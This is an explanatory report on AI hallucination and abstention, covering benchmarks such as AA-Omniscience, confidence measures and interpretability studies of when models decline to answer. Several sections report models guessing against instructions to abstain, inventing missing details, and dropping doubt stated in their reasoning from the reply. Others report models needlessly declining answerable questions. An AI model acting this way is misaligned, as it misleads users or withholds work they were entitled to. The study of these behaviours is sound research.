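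Even the better models classified most of the faulty questions as sound, and their confidence in their answers was almost useless for detecting false premises. Methods that separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on SelfAware, an older test, did far worse on these real questions. The researchers attribute most of the earlier success to peculiarities of that test.

Models are more likely to leave a false claim unchallenged when the user insists on it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims into queries with five degrees of presupposition. The mildest were neutral questions about the claim, and the strongest were demands for an article supporting it, with citations. Even with reasoning turned on, models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims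 on average, and 37% to 70% in the strongest version. In that version, however, a model may write a one-sided article because the user asked for one, not because it treats the claim as true.

Models may also be more likely to accept a false premise if it helps them finish a task. In experiments described in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models detected missing information but adopted an invented premise that supplied it. They did not adopt premises that were equally coherent and unsupported but didn't help with the task.

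Models that answer ordinary questions accurately can still fail when a question assumes something false. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots on same-day BBC news. The best answered about 95% of questions correctly, but performance dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

### Does reasoning help?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, with the ordinary models they were built from. They found that the reasoning models were worse at noticing faulty questions, although writing out the steps might be expected to help.

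| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention when warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models more accurate, but it lowered abstention by 20 percentage points in one and 28 in the other. On maths problems with missing information, s1.1 sometimes invented the missing details and solved the problem anyway.

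Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that the widely quoted 24-point average rests on only these two pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for correct final answers teaches them to be definite. Their more direct evidence is weaker. They followed two Tülu 3 models through post-training, and the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points. Ravikumar cites better support from a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning on maths problems made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even though the training involved no tools.

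Sathyanathan and colleagues got a more favourable result when they compared the same models with reasoning on and off. All six models challenged more false claims with reasoning on. The rate rose from 63% to 68% for GPT-5 Mini, from 69% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 55% to 67% for Qwen 3 8B. But the models also gave fewer neutral replies, so their remaining mistakes were more decisive.

These findings can both be right, because turning reasoning on is a different change from training a model to reason, and the questions differ too. Extra reasoning steps give a model more chances to check a false claim against what it remembers. If someone has deleted a number from a maths problem, the model can't recall it, so it may use the extra steps to fill the gap. This is only a possible explanation, and it doesn't account for Arena's finding that reasoning made several model families worse at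 rejecting nonsense.

The amount of reasoning has no consistent effect either. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which fell on one maths dataset. Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, explained invented terms as if they were real 55% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. They counted only finished replies, and at medium the model often ran out of space before answering.

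Models sometimes express doubt while reasoning and then leave it out of the reply. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which two models ended up supporting a false claim, and in 57% of them the reasoning expressed uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern in questions that had no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain.

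## How often do current models guess at facts they do not know?

When a test asks about real facts instead of invented ones, the model knows some of the answers, so to be useful, the test has to measure both how much the model knows and what it does when it doesn't know.

One early benchmark is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI also suggested subtracting a penalty for wrong answers, since a score that counts only right answers rewards guessing. Researchers have since used SimpleQA to test whether models guess less when told about such a penalty.

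The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a harder test built on the same idea. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used a software agent to draw questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. The agent rewrote or discarded any questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. The company wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and it tried them on models from many developers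 to make sure that the final set was difficult.

The models take this test without documents or search tools, so they must rely on what they learned in training. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A model that guesses is therefore violating its instructions.

Another language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and the grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

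In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original test with version 1.1. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company also published a separate set for others to use. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical.

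### Three measures

Let N be the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The remaining replies are abstentions and partially correct answers. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

- Accuracy = c / N, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- Hallucination rate = i / (N − c), the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.
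- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N, which runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 60% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 60% of those questions and abstained or was partially correct on the rest, not that 60% of all its answers were false.

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest, while model B answers 55% correctly and gives wrong answers to only 5% of the rest. If neither gives partially correct answers, the results for 100 questions are as follows.

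| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 52 |
| Model B | 55 | about 2 | about 43 | 5% | about 53 |

The models' net scores are nearly equal, but about one in five of model A's answers is wrong, compared with one in 25 of model B's. However, model A gives 15 more right answers, while model B declines to answer more than 40 questions.

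The near-tie depends on setting the net score's penalty at L = 1, so that one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good (L = 3), model A would score 16 and model B about 48. If it did a quarter as much harm as a right one did good (L = 0.25), model A would lead by about 66 to 54.

Two real models had nearly equal net scores on the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a net score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43. GPT-6 Astra was right more often (63% to 50%), but its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 15% for Argon.

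The net score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

### Where the latest models stand

The table gives results on version 1.1 for leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it replies. Values marked ≈ are estimates calculated from the published figures.

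| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | ≈4–5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | ≈2% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | ≈65–79% | 59% | ≈12–21% | ≈44–67 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard gives the published figures for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives those for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks that model second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its accuracy should lie between those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate for Claude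 Fable 5.2 is a rough estimate, because rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 51% to 63%.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the highest net score. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, as does GPT-6.2 Astra. The Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly and usually decline when they can't give the right answer. Excluding partially correct answers, about 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers are wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 13% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21% for Claude Opus 5.5.

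Claude Fable 5.2 probably has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it gives fewer wrong answers. It answers all but 21% of the questions correctly, which leaves fewer that it could get wrong. Someone choosing between the two on hallucination rate alone could pick the model that gives more wrong answers.

Some of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.2 may come from a different Claude model, because Anthropic's safety system can pass flagged questions to one and the leaderboard results include its answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's whole set of tests, mostly on scientific questions. In late October, Google was offering both Gemini 4 models only to selected users.

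On nonsensical questions, by contrast, Claude models were well ahead of Google's. But those tests used older Gemini models, and Google's models seem to have changed since. Jackson and colleagues listed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that combined fairly high accuracy with many wrong guesses. The two kinds of test may also measure different skills.

Results from the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original version and 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's was 51% and 50%. Comparing Argon's result on version 1.1 with another model's result on the original could make a change in the questions look like a difference between the models.

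### Does knowing more go with guessing less?

The results give little support to the idea that models with more knowledge also have a better sense of where their knowledge ends.

At launch, GPT-5 (high) and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. On KGHaluBench, a separate benchmark from February 2026 with its own questions and scoring, two models had the same knowledge score, 38.8%, but hallucination rates of 30.0% and 58.7%.

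Small models can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the version 1.1 leaderboard, at 8%. Some leading models guess far more often, though they have hundreds of times as many parameters.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its net score. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than newer models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, that did better on most other tests.

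Changes over time are more revealing because they show what happened as developers' models learned more. All figures in this table are from the original version of the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | ≈49% | ≈31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max, 2026) | 67% | 73% | ≈24% |
| GPT-5 (high, 2025) | 39% | 81% | ≈49% |
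| GPT-6 Astra (max, 2026) | 63% | 51% | ≈19% |

Each developer's newer model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than its older model. The hallucination rate fell for the newer OpenAI model but rose for the newer Claude model. The newer Claude model made fewer mistakes because it could answer more questions correctly, even though it was less likely to decline the ones it couldn't.

Models released closer together show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had slightly higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). That is about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions. The net score didn't change, but the older model was better for anyone harmed more by a wrong answer than helped by a right one.

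The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, described a similar trade-off in Claude Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 10 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, and its hallucination rate is 7 points higher. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

One reason may be that models that know more also have more partial knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a court case can easily say so, while someone who has read about several similar cases may confuse them. As a model learns more, this kind of confusion may account for a larger share of the questions it still gets wrong. Each model's hallucination rate also covers only the questions that model didn't get right, so the rates compare models on different sets of questions.

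More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. For Claude Fable 5.2, accuracy rises from 77% at high effort to 79% at max effort, while the estimated hallucination rate stays close to 57%.

Knowledge and caution therefore seem largely separate, so developers could change how readily a model answers without first teaching it more facts. However, the gap between Google's latest models and the others does not show which part of their training caused it.

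### Wrong answers, bluffs and excessive caution

A model can give a wrong answer without bluffing. Suppose a calibrated model is 75% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, so it should answer them all. It would get 75 right and 25 wrong, for a net score of 50, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it answered every question that it didn't get right.

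This is an extreme case, but it shows why a hallucination rate of 59% doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra knowingly made up answers to 59% of the questions it couldn't answer. It may have had good reason to think some of those answers were right. Separating these from bluffs requires a measure of how sure the model was.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines questions it could have answered correctly. Some models declined about half the questions on KGHaluBench. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon fails to give a correct answer to 52% of the questions, nearly always because it declines or is only partially correct. Declining was the right choice if Argon knew almost nothing about the questions it declined, but if it had a better than even chance on many of them, it could raise its net score by answering those.

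The standard measures treat all abstentions alike, so they don't show whether a model declined questions it would have got wrong or ones it could have answered correctly. Testers could check by requiring the model to answer the questions it had declined and counting how many it got right. If it got 5% right, its caution would have withheld little useful knowledge, but at 60% it would have withheld a good deal.

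Accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. On the original version of the test, Argon's accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have learned fewer facts, or it may decline some questions that the older model would have attempted and answered correctly.

### What these tests leave out

AA-Omniscience has no separate category for hedged answers. The grader marks a question as not attempted only when the model gives no answer, so if 28.0 is incorrect, "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" counts as wrong, just as "28.0" does. A user would be more likely to check the hedged version. Two models with the same hallucination rate could therefore mislead people to very different degrees, and a model that learned to hedge its weakest guesses would not score any better for it.

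Banning search makes the test a cleaner measure of memory but less realistic. Many chatbots can now look up obscure facts, and a model that guesses wrongly from memory might find the right answer online. But it first has to detect that it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may work well with search tools for this reason. They add that a model needs some knowledge to search efficiently, such as what an abbreviation in the question means.

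The company also selected the questions for difficulty, so they are much harder than most of what people ask. A model that gets 17% of them wrong will probably make far fewer mistakes on everyday questions. But everyday users rarely tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and without that instruction models may guess at a larger share of what they don't know. The test can't show which effect is bigger.

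Questions with a one-word or one-number answer also differ from requests for longer replies, such as a summary of someone's career. A long reply may contain dozens of factual claims, and a model that doesn't know one of them can avoid guessing by leaving it out without saying so, which it can't do when asked for a single fact. The reader may never notice the omission.

The net score gives every mistake the same weight, however much harm it could do. An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. At launch, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three different developers. A hospital or law firm would learn more from a model's results in its own field, scored with a penalty that reflects the harm a mistake there would do.

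## Can a model tell that it does not know?

To tell a bluff from a reasonable mistake, researchers need a measure of the model's confidence, which they can get without relying on the wording of its reply. Their results suggest that models often have usable information about the limits of their knowledge but don't always act on it.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined two kinds of confidence. The definitions are still useful, though the paper's models, with up to 52 billion parameters, are now of historical interest.

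P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being right. To measure it, the researchers first had the model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it gave to A.

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples and, on short questions, when the model saw five of its own answers before judging one of them. For example, if those answers name four different people as the third president, the disagreement is a reason for doubt. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

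P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. The researchers collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the true P(IK) was about 67%. They then trained the model to predict this value.

They scored the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a model that put 91% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, despite being badly overconfident about its mistakes.

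On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. The model trained only on trivia also did well on arithmetic (0.93), but much less well on writing Python functions (0.69), maths word problems (0.62) and completing passages from stories (0.61). Its confidence on unfamiliar tasks was often badly calibrated, and mostly too low.

A model could also do well at predicting whether it can answer a question by learning which questions are hard for models in general. Aijaz and colleagues found that different models miss many of the same facts, so general difficulty would be a good guide. Kadavath and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests some knowledge specific to the model, but the effect was small.

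The models also had trouble recognising when none of the available answers was right. Replacing one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. It could judge which answer was most plausible but could not reliably tell whether any was correct.

### Other ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. This measure works well for multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter or number. In free text, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", split the probability between them, so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be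 worded in many ways.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making something up each time. A low value is harder to interpret, because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. The method also requires generating ten answers to assess one.

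Researchers can instead use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers record them for many questions, label each question as, for example, answerable or unanswerable, and train the probe to predict the label. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models.

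A probe can also find information that has no effect on what the model does. In *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), probes of models that answer questions about videos detected missing visual evidence with an AUROC of up to 0.91, but the models seldom said that it was missing. Researchers test whether a signal affects a model's replies by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening the signal and checking whether the replies change.

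### How a familiar name can mislead a model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used steering to study how models recognise unfamiliar subjects. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of simpler patterns, few of which are active at once. Some patterns were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the patterns for unknown subjects was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

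These patterns affected the replies. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects and could also decline a question about a famous player. Removing the pattern from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The intervention was strong, about twice the size of the activations it altered, and had less effect on the larger Gemma model and on Llama 3.1 8B.

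The patterns also affected recall. Parts of the model called attention heads pick out facts associated with a name and carry them to where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" pattern made them attend less to known names too.

Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in the base model, and the same patterns influenced refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal rather than created a new one.

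Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads it to say it has too little information is active unless something suppresses it. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches the circuit off, and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the signal, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model claimed, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

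The signal can also misfire without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the signal may still switch off the default, and the model then produces a plausible but false answer.

A model's familiarity with a subject is only a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that subject. A model may have read thousands of pages about Einstein without learning who his dentist was. This account is probably incomplete, since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

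Some signs of doubt concern the answer more directly. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that an older Gemma chat model had answered and found a pattern in the model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. The pattern was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

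### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers even when it has signs that it shouldn't, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

They began with the moment before a model produces the first token of its reply, when every possible token has a score called a logit. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated all others as beginning an answer. They then calculated a margin:

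Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the leading answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the leading abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

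The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Why some questions can't be answered | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer, as with unsolved problems | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage supplied does not contain the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
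| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

The average AUROC was 0.81, so the margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

On MuSiQue, the margin best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, yet the models declined 42% of the answerable ones. Much of the problem there was that the threshold for answering was too strict, and answering more readily should have reduced total errors. On SQuAD 2.0, the models often declined answerable questions and often answered unanswerable ones, so they also needed a better way to tell the two apart.

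Next, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that affect the margin. A model processes text in layers of many components, each of which adds to a running total. The margin is therefore roughly the sum of their contributions, some pushing towards answering and others towards abstaining.

To find the important components, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each candidate. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open every gate and then to close every gate. The gates on components that didn't matter moved with the pressure. The researchers labelled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open against the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed against the pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2%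 of a model's components, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

On unanswerable questions, the running total moved towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. The total then dropped sharply when the model declined, but kept rising for longer and fell too late when it answered. The researchers conclude that early components build up a push towards answering, which later components often correct too weakly.

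Some of their other results don't fit this account neatly. Removing the commitment-promoting components changed 32% of all decisions from declining to answering, and only 3% the other way. If these components simply pushed towards answering, removing them should have made the models decline more. The researchers attribute the result to the components also helping the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Consistent with this, the AUROC fell by 0.17 without them.

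The labels depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, so a component labelled "abstention-promoting" can push towards answering on both. The evidence that the models have a usable signal is therefore stronger than the evidence for an early push and a weak late correction.

Strengthening the late corrections made the models more cautious but no better at choosing when to decline. When the researchers amplified the components that promote abstention up to threefold, the models answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but declined 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%.

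The researchers did better by training a small neural network to decide whether the model should answer, using each component's contribution as input. It made the right choice for 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's margin did, and cut the number of answerable questions wrongly declined by a factor of 2.5. A similar network using randomly chosen components hardly improved on the margin, so the choice of components mattered. However, an existing method that applies a probe to the full activations reached 79%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the circuit.

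The paper is less informative about facts that a model never learned. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue test whether a model detects that its documents lack the answer, and KUQ tests whether it identifies questions that nobody can answer. The paper also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, which AA-Omniscience counts. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on the paper's datasets, perhaps partly because ten answers of "I don't know" are perfectly consistent.

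### Does confidence drive abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came closer to testing memory. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them always correct. In the first phase, models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave it, adjusted to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They separately asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct.

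In the second phase, the models received the same questions with abstaining added as a fifth option. The prompt included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Its chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, by about 12 points for a 10-point rise.

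GPT-4o abstained on many questions that it got right when it had to answer. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% right. With the option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%. For every 100 questions, it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers but also about 34 fewer right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, the option to abstain raises its score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points.

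The researchers then used steering to test for cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B. They took the average activations from 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 on which it was not. Adding this difference to the activations on other questions made the model more confident, and subtracting it made the model less confident. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

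This shows that something in those activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining. The difference between the groups could therefore include a general inclination to answer or abstain, as well as confidence that an answer is right. In a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

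In a final phase, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. At a threshold of about 46%, it abstained half the time when it was 80% confident, though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction.

### How both findings can hold

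Kumaran and colleagues find that models decline when their confidence is low, while Nguyen and colleagues find that models answer despite internal signs that they shouldn't. These findings are compatible, because a model's confidence can determine whether it answers and still lead it to answer when it shouldn't. Suppose a model declines whenever it is less than 30% sure of its answer. It will answer a question when it is 40% sure and decline one when it is 20% sure. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it should decline both.

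The two papers also test different abilities. Every question in the multiple-choice experiment included the right answer among its options, so a model mainly had to judge how sure it was of one option. The Commit-Abstain Circuit questions required a model to notice that no answer was available. The difficulty with "none of the above" in 2022 is an early example of how a model can judge its confidence in an option but fail to notice when no answer is available.

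Both papers find that a model's activations contain more information than any single measure of confidence captures. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe could predict both the probability of the chosen option and the model's stated confidence, which were only weakly related. Each measure also helped predict whether the model would abstain, although stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately than the option's probability did.

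Reading the separate components greatly improved decisions about whether a question could be answered. In the multiple-choice experiment, however, a probe was no better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 against 0.62). Kumaran and colleagues also found no sign that hidden knowledge of the correct answer influenced the model's abstentions. Models may therefore be better at detecting that a question has no available answer than at detecting that their own memory is wrong.

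### Falsehoods learned as fact

A model's confidence depends on what it has learned, including anything false. If many of its training texts attribute a quotation to the wrong person, it may recall that name easily, repeat it every time and give it a high P(True). The known-entity signal would not prevent the answer, because the name would be familiar. The model may be just as confident about a fact that was true during training but has since changed.

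A probe trained on answers that people have marked as right or wrong could do somewhat better, because the marks add information from outside the model. It might learn, for example, that the model is often wrong about famous quotations, and lower its score for all of them. A low score would be a reason to check a quotation, but the model or its user would need another source to find out whether it is wrong.

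## Why do models guess instead of admitting ignorance?

Models often answer even when they have usable signs that they don't know the answer. Researchers have found reasons for guessing in both pretraining, which produces a base model that predicts text, and post-training, which turns that model into an assistant.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) argues that pretraining produces falsehoods for statistical reasons, and that the way developers test models stops post-training from removing them. The paper proves the statistical claim mathematically, but its claim about testing rests mostly on an argument about incentives, for which the evidence is more mixed.

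### Producing statements and judging them

Models learn some falsehoods from false training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if all its training text were true. Their proof compares producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Suppose that half of the statements to be judged are true and appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as a judge: a statement passes if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

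err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and their share of the training text. When falsehoods far outnumber truths and δ is small, a model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

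The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts a falsehood, it has given that falsehood a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the statements to be judged, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's output errors as to its judging errors. If the model rejects true statements, it has given each of them a low probability. A calibrated model must still give the statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Few of those statements are true, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

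If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, for example, a model with no other clue gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. All 365 dates fall below it and are judged wrong, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the statements to be judged, so misjudging it makes err_iiv ½. With δ at 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

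### Facts that appear once

Statisticians can estimate the share of facts missing from a model's training text, even though nobody can list those facts. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and colleagues apply to facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

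In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, the errors come from facts the model has never seen, even if it has memorised every fact it has seen. The facts seen only once just indicate how many unseen facts there are, though people sometimes misread this as a claim that models forget whatever they have seen only once. The proof works because training can't depend on an answer that the training text leaves out. We can therefore imagine the right answer being drawn at random after training ends, and no training method can prepare a model for that.

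The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

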